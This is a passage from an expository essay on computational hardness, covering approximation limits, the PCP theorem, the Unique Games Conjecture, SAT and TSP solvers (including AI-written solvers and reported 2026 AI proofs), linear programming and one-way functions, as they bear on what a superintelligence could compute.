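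Suppose there are *n* items, each light enough to fit in the bag, and the most valuable is worth V. Rounding every value down to a multiple of V/(100n) loses at most V/100 in all. The best load is worth at least V, so the load found this way is within 1% of the best. The table has at most 100n^2 totals, and filling it in takes about 100n^3 steps. For 1,000 items that is about 10^11 steps, or a minute or two on a laptop. Making the error ten times smaller takes only ten times as many steps.

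For the travelling salesman problem (TSP), another of Adams's examples, how close a solver can get depends on how distances are measured. If the cities are points on a flat map and distances are straight lines, a polynomial-time method can again come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell discovered this independently in 1996. Arora's method divides the map into smaller and smaller squares and lets the tour cross their sides only at a limited number of evenly spaced points. It then combines routes through small squares into routes through larger ones. The detours to the crossing points add only a small percentage to the tour's length. The running time rises much more steeply with accuracy than it does for knapsack.

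Road distances don't follow straight lines, but going directly from one city to another is never longer than going via a third. With only this assumption, the problem is called the *metric* TSP. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a method with a ratio of 1.5:

1. Join all the cities with the shortest possible tree of links. The tree is shorter than the best tour, because removing one link from the tour leaves a tree.
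2. Pair up the cities that have an odd number of links, as cheaply as possible, and link each pair. This costs at most half the best tour. Visiting only those cities, in the tour's order, gives a loop no longer than the tour, and its alternate links form two pairings, so the cheaper pairing is at most half the loop.
3. Every city now has an even number of links, so a route can follow each link exactly once. Shorten it by skipping cities it has already visited.

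Nobody improved on 1.5 until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by about 10^-36.

If the distances can be any numbers, such as air fares, no fast method can guarantee a tour within a fixed ratio of the cheapest unless P = NP. Deciding whether a network's existing links allow a round trip that visits every city exactly once is NP-complete. Suppose each existing link has a fare of 1 and each missing link has an enormous fare. The cheapest tour then costs *n*, the number of cities, if such a round trip exists, and an enormous amount if it doesn't. Even a fast method that guaranteed only a tour within a million times the cheapest fare would therefore settle the NP-complete question.

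The *maximum clique* problem is nearly as bad. This is the party problem again, where the goal is to find the largest group of people who all get along. Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that, in a network of *n* people, it is NP-hard to distinguish a largest group of n^0.9 people from a largest group of n^0.1, and the same holds for powers closer to 1 and 0. For a million people, those numbers are about 250,000 and 4, though the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a similar result for the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. For that problem, the error that is NP-hard to avoid grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

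### Flipping coins for MAX-3SAT

Adams's remaining example is *MAX-3SAT*, where the aim is to make as many clauses of a 3SAT formula true as possible. One method is to set each variable to true or false by flipping a coin. A clause with three different variables is false only if all three of its terms are false, which has a 1 in 8 chance. On average, then, this method satisfies 7/8 of the clauses.

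A computer can guarantee 7/8 without relying on luck. It sets the variables one at a time, and each time chooses the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if coins decide the rest. Take the formula from the party example:

(a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

The expected number of satisfied clauses starts at 1.75. Making *a* true satisfies the left-hand clause and leaves the right-hand one with a 3/4 chance of being satisfied, so the total is still 1.75. The computer then makes *b* false, because that raises the total to 2, while making it true would lower it to 1.5.

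In 1997 Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even for formulas that some setting satisfies completely. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction on every formula than setting the variables by coin flips achieves on average. This is one of the best cases for the sceptics' argument. Satisfying 7/8 of the clauses is also often useless. If the formula describes a cipher, a setting that violates even one clause gives the wrong key.

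### How the PCP theorem makes such results possible

Cook's translation of NP problems into formulas is not enough to prove that approximation is hard. When the answer to the original problem is no, no setting of the variables satisfies every clause, but some setting may satisfy all but one. A method that always got within 0.1% of the best value might then be unable to distinguish yes from no. Theorists instead need a translation that creates a gap, so that when the answer is no, every setting breaks at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

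The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof") of 1992 provides one. For every problem in NP, a yes answer has a polynomially long proof that a computer can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and if the answer is no, anything offered as a proof fails at least half the time.

In an ordinary proof, one wrong line among a million can ruin the argument, and a spot check would probably miss it. The original proof of the PCP theorem rewrites ordinary proofs in a redundant code made from polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree have different values at almost every point, so a single mistake affects a large part of the encoded proof.

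To turn the checker into a formula, we treat each bit of the proof as a variable. For each random choice the checker could make, we write a few clauses that are all true exactly when that check passes. If the answer is no, every setting of the bits fails at least half the checks, and each failed check makes at least one clause false, so at least a fixed fraction of all the clauses are false.

Håstad designed a checker that reads only three bits of a proof and tests whether their sum is odd or even, whichever is required. If the answer is yes, some proof passes nearly always, but if the answer is no, none passes much more than half the time. Four of the eight possible combinations of three bits fail the test, and each can be excluded by one clause. A failed test therefore breaks exactly one of its four clauses, so if half the tests fail, one clause in eight is broken and 7/8 of the clauses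 are satisfied.

### Max-Cut and the Goemans–Williamson method

*Max-Cut* is the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point by coin flip puts half the lines between the groups on average. For decades nobody could guarantee a much better fraction, until Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method with a far better guarantee in the 1990s.

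Their method gives each point an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. A line between two points whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming can find the arrows with the highest total score in polynomial time. That total is at least as large as the best cut, because any cut is a special case in which the arrows in one group point north and the others point south.

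The arrows usually point in many directions, so the method slices the space in half at random through the centre and groups the points by which side their arrows are on. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians. For a triangle, the best arrows are 120 degrees apart and score 0.75 per line, or 2.25 in total. The slice separates each pair with probability 2/3, so it cuts two lines on average, which is the maximum for a triangle.

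The guarantee comes from comparing the chance of cutting a line with its score. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, give the ratio as

minimum over θ of (θ/π) / ((1 − cos θ)/2) ≈ 0.878

The ratio of a line's chance of being cut to its score is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees, where it is just over 0.878. The average cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the total score. The total score is at least as large as the best cut, so the average cut is also at least 0.878 times the best cut.

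The ratio 0.878 seemed to be a product of the method, so one might have expected a better method to beat it. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) gives 16/17, or about 0.941, as the lowest ratio that earlier work had proved NP-hard to exceed. Nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could achieve a ratio between 0.878 and 0.941.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

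In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that, if true, would close this gap and many others. It concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where the variables are whole numbers that wrap around after reaching some large *p*, like the hours on a clock. The conjecture, as the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz states it in a talk abstract on Aaronson's blog, is that finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them.

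The equations are called *unique* games because the value of either variable in an equation determines the other. If all the equations could be satisfied at once, a solver could easily find a solution by guessing one variable, working out its neighbours, then their neighbours, and trying another guess if this led to a contradiction. With 1% of the equations wrong, the errors soon spread through the chain of deductions.

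Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best ratio any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every *constraint satisfaction problem*, in which each constraint involves a few variables and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. He showed that, if the conjecture is true, a semidefinite program followed by suitable rounding is the best polynomial-time method for all of them.

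Many theorists doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. The strongest partial result, as Fei and colleagues explain, was that it is NP-hard to satisfy even a tiny fraction of the equations when half of them can be satisfied. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 friends began texting Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture, about rumours that OpenAI had a proof. Minzer, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang proved a related conjecture about equations in which the value of one variable leaves four possible values for the other. Their result implies that colouring a network so that no two linked points are alike is NP-hard with any fixed number of colours, even if three are enough.

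OpenAI released its proof on 6 October. Proofs of this kind require the answers to be encoded and test the encoding in a few places. The difficulty is finding a test that correct encodings nearly always pass and that rejects the others, while keeping the constraints unique. Moshkovitz describes the innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". The test changes the code's input slightly at random, which rarely affects a correct answer.

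The Unique Games proof comes with a Lean version. Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, but a reader still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended theorem. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have formal statements that leave out the paper's main theorem. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), however, reports that the 475 files for the Unique Games proof cover the full statement and prove the PCP theorem and Håstad's result about three-bit tests from scratch.

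OpenAI also proved the main consequences without using the conjecture. The catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists proofs that it is NP-hard to beat the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut, or to guarantee any fixed ratio below 2 for *vertex cover*. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of junctions where cameras can be placed so that every street has one at an end. A simple method repeatedly picks a street with no camera and puts one at both ends. Any solution needs a camera at an end of each street picked, so this method uses at most twice the minimum. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the direct proofs also cover constraint satisfaction problems in general.

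So for these problems the known guarantees are the best possible unless P = NP. The AI that found the proof could not have found a better polynomial-time guarantee instead, and neither can a more intelligent successor. But the limits differ greatly from one problem to another:

| Problem | Polynomial-time guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Within any chosen percentage | The exact optimum |
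| TSP in the plane | Within any chosen percentage | The exact optimum |
| Metric TSP | Just under 1.5 times the shortest tour | Within 0.8% of the shortest tour |
| Vertex cover | Twice the minimum | Any fixed ratio below 2 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the maximum | Any fixed ratio above that |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the clauses | Any fixed fraction above that |
| Colouring a 3-colourable network | About n^0.2 colours | Any fixed number of colours |
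| Maximum clique | Barely more than 1/n of the largest | 1/n^0.99 of the largest |

For the metric TSP, the best guarantee from known algorithms is still far from what has been proven hard to achieve, so a much better method may exist.

### Doing better than the guarantee

The hard instances these theorems produce can be enormous. The Unique Games proof turns a 3SAT formula of size n into an instance of size n^c, where Xie describes c as a tower of exponentials. If c were only 100, a formula of size 10 would become an instance of size 10^100. A laptop can solve a formula that small instantly, so the theorem gives no reason to think that unique games of any size we will ever meet are hard.

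A guarantee also has to cover every instance, and many instances have features that make them easier. The blog post *unique games a three act play* (2010) describes a polynomial-time method by Konstantin and Yury Makarychev for unique games on *expanders*, networks in which every group of points has many links to the rest. Max-Cut is easier to approximate when each point has only a few lines. Buhai and colleagues adjust the random slice so that each point can respond to its neighbours' positions. If no point has more than *d* lines, this raises the ratio above 0.878 by about 1/*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they show that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out a larger gain. For MAX-3SAT, if each variable appears in at most *d* clauses, a method can beat 7/8 by about 1/√*d*.

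The Goemans–Williamson method also lets a solver check how close its cut is to the best one on a particular network. The arrows' total score is never lower than the number of lines in the best cut. If the score is 1,000 and the solver finds a cut of 985 lines by any method, even guessing, that cut is within 1.5% of the best. TSP solvers use similar bounds to show that their tours are optimal or nearly optimal, on maps where the general guarantee would allow a tour almost 50% longer than the shortest.

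## Are the problems met in practice easier than the worst case?

NP-hardness and the limits on approximation concern the hardest instances of each size. The central reply to the argument from hardness is that the instances people need to solve are usually much easier. A cartoon in Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness shows an employee who can't find a fast method and points out that a crowd of famous computer scientists can't either. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow takes the cartoon to mean that you could give up on a problem once you had shown it to be NP-complete. Fortnow now calls NP-completeness a starting point, because good tools often solve practical instances of SAT and the TSP or come close to the best answer.

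### How a SAT solver works

Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. Suppose an installer has to choose among five software packages. The variable *a* is true if it installs package a, and likewise for *b* to *e*. The formula has five clauses:

1. not-a or not-c or d (packages a and c together need d)
2. not-a or not-d or e (a and d together need e)
3. not-c or not-d or not-e (c, d and e clash)
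4. c or not-d (d needs c)
5. b or d or e (the user needs at least one of these)

The solver looks for a setting that makes all five clauses true:

- Guess: it makes *a* true. This doesn't force any other variable, so it guesses that *b* is true and then that *c* is true.
- Propagate: only one term in clause 1 can still be true, so *d* must be true. Clause 2 then makes *e* true in the same way.
- Hit a conflict: *c*, *d* and *e* are all true, so clause 3 is false.
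- Learn a clause: the solver traces the conflict back to its causes. *e* is true because of *a* and *d*, and *d* is true because of *a* and *c*. So *a* and *c* are enough to cause the conflict, and the solver adds the clause "not-a or not-c" to the formula.
- Jump back: the guess about *b* had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver drops its guesses about *b* and *c*, keeps *a*, and uses the new clause to make *c* false. Clause 4 then makes *d* false. If the solver now guesses that *b* is true, all the clauses are true and package e is optional.

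The new clause rules out every setting in which *a* and *c* are both true, which is 8 of the 32. A learned clause with two terms rules out a quarter of all settings, even if the formula has a million variables, and the solver doesn't have to check those settings one by one. If no setting satisfies the formula, the solver eventually learns enough clauses to reach a contradiction without guessing any values. The learned clauses form a proof that a separate program can check.

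### What SAT solvers can solve

Clause learning still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it can solve some very large formulas quickly. In 2012 Jussi Rintanen reported that a solver solved a planning formula with about 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible ways to set those variables has about six million digits.

Every year researchers enter their solvers in the SAT Competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The organisers look for challenging formulas, and they listed the answers to 62 of them as unknown.

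SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives the planned size of the 2026 contest as 300 to 600 formulas. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that competed, gives the best results on one processor core and on many:

| Cores | Time limit per formula | Total processor time allowed | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 seconds | 300 |
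| 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 seconds | 301 |

The 800-core solver had 32 times as much processor time as the single-core one but solved only 9% more formulas. Some computing power is wasted when many cores share a problem, but the result still fits the sceptics' point that a huge increase in computing power helps little against exponential growth.

### Solvers written by AI

Better methods can achieve more than raw computing power, and AI systems now write them. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which two Claude models plan and write changes to existing SAT solvers. It started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran for 70 rounds, testing each new version on that year's formulas. Its best solver then solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, which the system had not used, compared with 334 for the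 official winner on the same machines. The winner's developers had also used language models, according to Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, although Yu and colleagues call that solver human-designed.

SATLUTION improved general-purpose solvers by about 4%. Green and colleagues got larger gains by having an AI agent write specialized solvers for each of 189 families of formulas. A family might come from a single program-checking tool. The agent worked with 80% of the formulas in a family, and they tested the resulting solvers on the rest. Each solver cost an average of $37 to produce. The specialized solvers beat the best of four recent competition winners on 64% of the families. The average speedup was fivefold, including the time to check the answers, and on 14% of the families it was at least a hundredfold. A general solver built from over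 a hundred early specialized solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

The agent picked suitable algorithms for the specialists from the existing literature, often after working out what the formula described. Translating a circuit into clauses produces a long list in which the circuit is no longer visible. About 39% of the specialists reconstructed a circuit from such a list, and 41% reconstructed a network. These specialists could then use methods that work on circuits or networks but not on formulas in general.

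The gains were smaller in actual use. Green and colleagues put specialised solvers into five real systems, and in only two did these solvers beat the system's usual tool on new tasks. Some of the other systems already had specialised solvers.

AI can also design good methods for other practical problems. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) asked language models for methods to manage stock, direct queues and choose which products to offer. Given only a general description of each problem, the strongest model produced methods that matched or beat the best existing ones on almost all test instances.

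### What "structure" means

People often explain these successes by saying that practical instances have structure. Theorists have several ways to make this precise.

*Treewidth* measures how nearly a formula breaks up into small parts. A formula's variables can be put into overlapping groups, arranged in a tree, so that the variables of every clause appear together in some group and the groups containing any given variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. A timetable in which each hour's choices affect only the next hour has a small treewidth, however many hours it covers.

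A solver can start at the ends of the tree's branches and list the settings of each group that satisfy its clauses. There are at most 2^(k+1) of them. It then moves inward, and keeps a setting only if it agrees with a surviving setting in each neighbouring group that the solver has already processed. The formula has a solution exactly when some setting survives in the last group. For *n* variables, this takes about

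2^(k+1) × n steps.

An instance with a million variables and a treewidth of 20 takes about 2 × 10^12 steps, or roughly half an hour on a laptop. With a treewidth of 60, a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need almost a month. The method is a *fixed-parameter algorithm*, whose running time may grow exponentially with some measure of structure, such as the treewidth *k*, but only polynomially with the size of the instance.

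A *backdoor* is a set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy once a solver sets them correctly. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described a logistics formula with nearly 7,000 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 possible settings, but there are about 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from nearly 7,000, so a solver can't find the backdoor by trying every set. A small backdoor explains why a short route to the solution exists, but not how the solver finds that route.

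Neither measure fully explains why SAT solvers succeed. They quickly solve many industrial formulas whose treewidth is far too large for the method above. No known measure reliably predicts which large formulas will be easy.

### Travelling salesman records

In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found a tour of 49 US cities by hand and proved that it was the shortest. The largest solved instance mentioned in *Complexity no Bar to AI* has 85,900 "cities", which are points on a computer chip, and the number of possible tours has about 386,500 digits. Solving this instance, in 2006, took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also mentions a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007. In 2025 William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and colleagues found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South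 Korea and proved that no shorter one exists.

Faster machines explain little of this progress, because extra speed helps so little against exponential growth. The gains came mostly from better versions of the idea that Dantzig and colleagues used in 1954:

1. Give every possible link between two cities a number, which is 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Require the numbers at each city to add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each city once.
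3. Allow fractions between 0 and 1, and find the numbers with the smallest total length. This total is never more than the length of the shortest tour, because a tour is one of the options.
4. If the answer consists of separate loops, add a rule that at least two links must leave each loop's group of cities. This excludes the loops but no tour. Then solve the problem again.
5. If fractions remain and no new rule removes them, choose a link and consider two cases, one with the link in the tour and one without it.

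When the smallest total in every remaining case is at least the length of a tour already found, that tour is optimal. Steps 2 to 4 are linear programs, and a solver may have to solve a huge number of them, usually with the simplex method, which can itself take exponential time on some inputs.

### The simplex method in theory and practice

*Linear programming* finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, such as profit, under constraints on other weighted sums, such as the hours and materials used. The solutions that meet the constraints form a flat-sided shape, a *polyhedron*, with one dimension for each variable. In ordinary problems like these, if there is a best solution, at least one is at a corner. The simplex method, which Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and follows edges to better corners until it can't improve.

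In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a squashed cube on which the simplex method, using Dantzig's rule for choosing edges, visits every corner, about 10^15 of them with 50 variables. Kukharenko (2025) notes that every known version of the method takes exponentially many steps on some instances. In practice, though, the number of steps is usually a few times the number of constraints.

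In a 1965 paper, Jack Edmonds proposed judging a method by how its running time grows with the size of the instance. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, recalls that Edmonds also warned against applying any such test too rigidly, and gave the simplex method as an example of an open case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but in practice it was far slower than the simplex method. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis's remark that for every polynomial-time algorithm, there is an exponential one he would rather run.

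In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of the gap with *smoothed analysis*. An adversary picks the worst instance x, and then small random errors of typical size σ change every number in it. If T is the number of steps, the smoothed running time is

maximum over x of the average of T(x + σ × random noise).

The smoothed running time equals the worst-case running time when the noise level σ is zero, and becomes an average-case running time when σ is large enough to swamp the original numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. The instances that force the method to take long paths depend on precisely chosen numbers, so slight random changes remove those paths.

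Their original bound included the 86th power of the number of constraints, which made it useless as an estimate. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts reduced the bound to about d^2.75/√σ steps for *d* variables, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the errors a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by only ten. They also proved that no version of the simplex method can improve much on this dependence on σ. The bound is still too high for most practical instances. With 1,000 variables it gives more than 100 million steps, whereas a few thousand are typical. The model is also unrealistic in giving every number a random error, since many numbers in real linear programs are exactly zero.

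### OpenAI's results on linear programming

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI resolved two old questions about linear programming. One was whether there is a *strongly polynomial* method, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has. In Khachiyan's method, the number of steps also depends on how many digits the problem's numbers have. The question was ninth on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for this century. OpenAI found such a method, and it uses no randomness, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

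OpenAI also answered a question about the paths the simplex method can take. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that on a polyhedron with *n* sides in *d* dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. An ordinary cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that needs about 5% more edges than Hirsch proposed. The weaker *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the number of edges needed is at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*, remained open. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

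OpenAI proved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture false. On some polyhedra, even the shortest path along the edges is longer than any polynomial allows, so no rule for choosing edges can make the traditional simplex method run in polynomial time on every instance. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect. Huiberts cites an AI model's figure of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest polyhedron in the construction. More importantly, simplex programs used in practice don't follow the edges exactly. For example, they shift the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

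A similar change to the rules shortens the paths themselves. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that a path with a polynomial number of steps always exists if steps may also cut through the interior in certain directions. The obstacle was the rule that a path must stay on the edges, which linear programming does not require.

This history shows that a method's exponential worst case can be a very poor guide to its usual speed, and that the problem itself may be easier than that worst case suggests. It doesn't show that NP-hard problems are easy in practice, because linear programming is in P.

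### Do we hear only about the problems that people could solve?

The main weakness of this reply is that the evidence so far comes largely from successes. Companies and researchers publicise the instances they solve, but nobody keeps a public list of the schedules, designs and proofs people gave up on. Baek's test also used only well-specified problems. Somebody had already reduced a messy business decision to a few numbers and a goal, which may be harder than solving the resulting problem.

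Competition results don't correct for this, because organisers choose the instances partly by difficulty. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* says that the organisers of a related contest limited the number of easy instances in 2026 because solvers had finished many of the previous year's instances very quickly. It also notes that "easy" is hard to define, because an instance is easy only for a particular algorithm. A solver's success rate in such a contest is therefore weak evidence of the share of real problems it could solve.

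Similarly, some instances stay on lists of unsolved problems only because nobody has tried a suitable method. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that the researcher Dmitry Rybin gave an AI agent five problems from MIPLIB, a standard library of optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For three that had been open for years, the agent proved in 11 to 34 minutes that a solution was optimal. It improved the best known answer to a fourth and made no progress on the fifth. For one of the three, a commercial solver had found the solution in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 processing threads, but nobody had proved it optimal.

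People also make their problems easier before giving them to a solver. Chip designers divide a circuit into blocks that a tool can check separately, and programmers avoid code that their checking tools can't handle. SAT solvers do well on the resulting formulas partly because engineers rejected designs that would have produced harder ones. This weakens the claim that the world is naturally full of easy instances. But it does not help the sceptics much, because a superintelligence could also choose plans and designs whose consequences it can compute. It would not have that choice when the problem comes from an opponent or from nature.

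Some very small formulas also make standard solvers fail. By the *pigeonhole principle*, 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. Encoding the opposite claim as a formula takes 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that refuting such formulas with only the kind of steps used in clause learning takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that relies on clause learning alone has no realistic chance of refuting the formula for 21 pigeons, even though solvers have handled other formulas with millions of variables.

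A child can solve the same problem by counting, and a program can solve it by adding up the constraints as inequalities. One of Green and colleagues' specialists does this for formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard, by recognising the board and showing that the formula calls for more rooks than the rows can hold. The single-core winner of the 2026 competition combines a clause-learning solver with a tool that detects symmetry, such as the pigeons being interchangeable, and avoids checking cases that differ only by a swap. Clause learning can also take exponential time on formulas about whether sums are odd or even, which a computer can solve quickly with the school method for simultaneous equations. The difficulty in these examples came from the method, not the problem, so a reasoner with more mathematical skill would have a large advantage.

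However, structure helps only if the solver can recognise it. One specialised solver did 10,000 times worse than the standard solvers on its test formulas. One formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and the agent that wrote the solver had seen no such example while writing it. Specialised solvers for many other families of formulas coped with this kind of shuffling, but someone trying to hide a problem's structure could do much more than shuffle it.

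### What would show how common hard instances are

Better evidence would come from problems collected before anyone knows how hard they are. Amazon, for example, said in 2022 that its security tools sent about a billion queries a day to automated solvers. A company like that could publish a random sample of its queries, including those that ran out of time. The share that failed would show roughly how common hard instances are in that use. Researchers could also ask engineers which designs they had abandoned because no tool could check them.

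A second test is to make the same real task steadily larger. If a delivery company's planning time rises by a factor of eight whenever the number of stops doubles, the problem will stay easy as stops are added. If each extra stop multiplies the time by 1.1, planning 100 stops may be easy, but planning 500 will take about 10^16 times as long.

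## Which problems are hard even on typical instances?

A SAT solver can handle a planning formula with 20 million variables because the underlying task has structure. The same solver can fail on a random formula with a few hundred variables, which lacks that structure. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical instances and choose them for that reason. But nobody has proved that random SAT or the cryptographic problems are hard on typical instances, and in 2026 AI systems weakened several problems that cryptographers had relied on.

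### Random 3SAT and its threshold

Each clause of a random 3SAT formula contains three variables chosen at random, each negated independently with probability 1/2. How hard the formula is to solve depends mostly on *r*, the ratio of clauses to variables.

Any given setting makes a clause true with probability 7/8, so the average number of solutions to a formula with *n* variables is

2^n × (7/8)^(rn).

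If *r* is above about 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so almost no large formula has a solution. Solutions actually disappear at a lower ratio, about 4.27 clauses per variable. With 100 variables at that ratio, the average is still about 220,000 solutions, but a minority of formulas have most of them and many have none. Physicists calculated this threshold with methods for studying disordered magnets. In 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that these methods give the right threshold when each clause has enough terms, but their proof doesn't cover clauses with three terms.

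David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that solvers take longest near the threshold. Well below it, a formula has so many solutions that most guesses lead to one, while well above it, a wrong guess soon causes a contradiction. Near the threshold, a solver can set a large share of the variables before it detects that one of its first guesses was wrong.

Extra clauses make it easier to show that a random formula has no solution, but the proof almost always still has exponential length if it uses only the kind of steps in clause learning. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1988 for any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold.

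Finding a solution when one exists can be much easier. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced *survey propagation*, which estimates how strongly the clauses constrain each variable, fixes the most constrained variables and repeats. Versions of it soon solved formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, within 2% of the threshold.

### The overlap gap property

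When clauses have many terms, the known algorithms fail much further below the threshold. The *overlap gap property* helps explain why. A formula has this property if any two of its solutions are either very similar or very different. For example, any two might agree on more than 95% of the variables or fewer than 70%, but never in between.

This defeats any *stable* algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes only slightly when the formula changes slightly. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced the argument in 2014 for a different problem. For formulas it goes roughly like this:

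1. Take two unrelated random formulas, A and B, and turn A into B by replacing one clause at a time. Run the algorithm after each replacement.
2. Compare each answer with the answer for A. The agreement starts at 100% and ends at about 50%, because B has nothing to do with A.
3. The algorithm is stable, so the agreement falls in small steps. At some point it must lie between 70% and 95%.
4. If the gap also holds between solutions of different formulas along the way, which takes a separate proof, no two solutions agree to that extent. The algorithm must therefore have given a wrong answer somewhere.

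Versions of this argument rule out algorithms that set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses, or that compute their answers with low-degree polynomials. In random formulas with *k* terms per clause, for large *k*, solutions exist up to a threshold of about 0.69 × 2^k clauses per variable, and an algorithm by Amin Coja-Oghlan finds them up to about 2^k × (ln k)/k. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used the argument in 2021 to prove that low-degree polynomials fail above about 4.9 times Coja-Oghlan's limit. If *k* is 100, Coja-Oghlan's algorithm works up to about 7% of the threshold, and low-degree polynomials fail above about a third of it.

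But the argument doesn't rule out algorithms that aren't stable. Random systems of equations that specify whether sums are odd or even also have the overlap gap property, yet the elimination method taught in school solves them quickly. That method isn't stable, because changing one equation can change a large part of its answer. The property is therefore good evidence that searching by small adjustments will fail, but weak evidence that a reasoner couldn't solve the problem with an algebraic shortcut.

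### One-way functions

Few people need to solve random formulas, but almost everyone relies on codes that need hard instances. Nearly all of these codes require a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. More exactly, a function f is one-way if:

- a polynomial-time method computes f(x) from x, and
- any polynomial-time method that receives f(x), for a random x of *n* bits, has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Negligible" means that the chance eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed power c.

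Multiplying two large random primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is probably hard for anyone without a quantum computer. A function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs is called a one-way function. Any one-way function is enough to build secret-key ciphers and digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message.

If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions, because anyone can check a guess at x by computing f on it. But P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that one exists, because it concerns only the worst case.

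A code's maker also needs to know the answers to its hard instances, but building an instance around a known answer can reveal that answer. Suppose someone picks a secret setting of the variables and writes random 3SAT clauses, discarding any that the secret setting makes false. Seven of the eight ways to negate a clause's terms remain, and the secret setting makes any given term true in four of those seven. With enough clauses, an eavesdropper can recover most of the secret by counting whether each variable appears more often with or without a "not".

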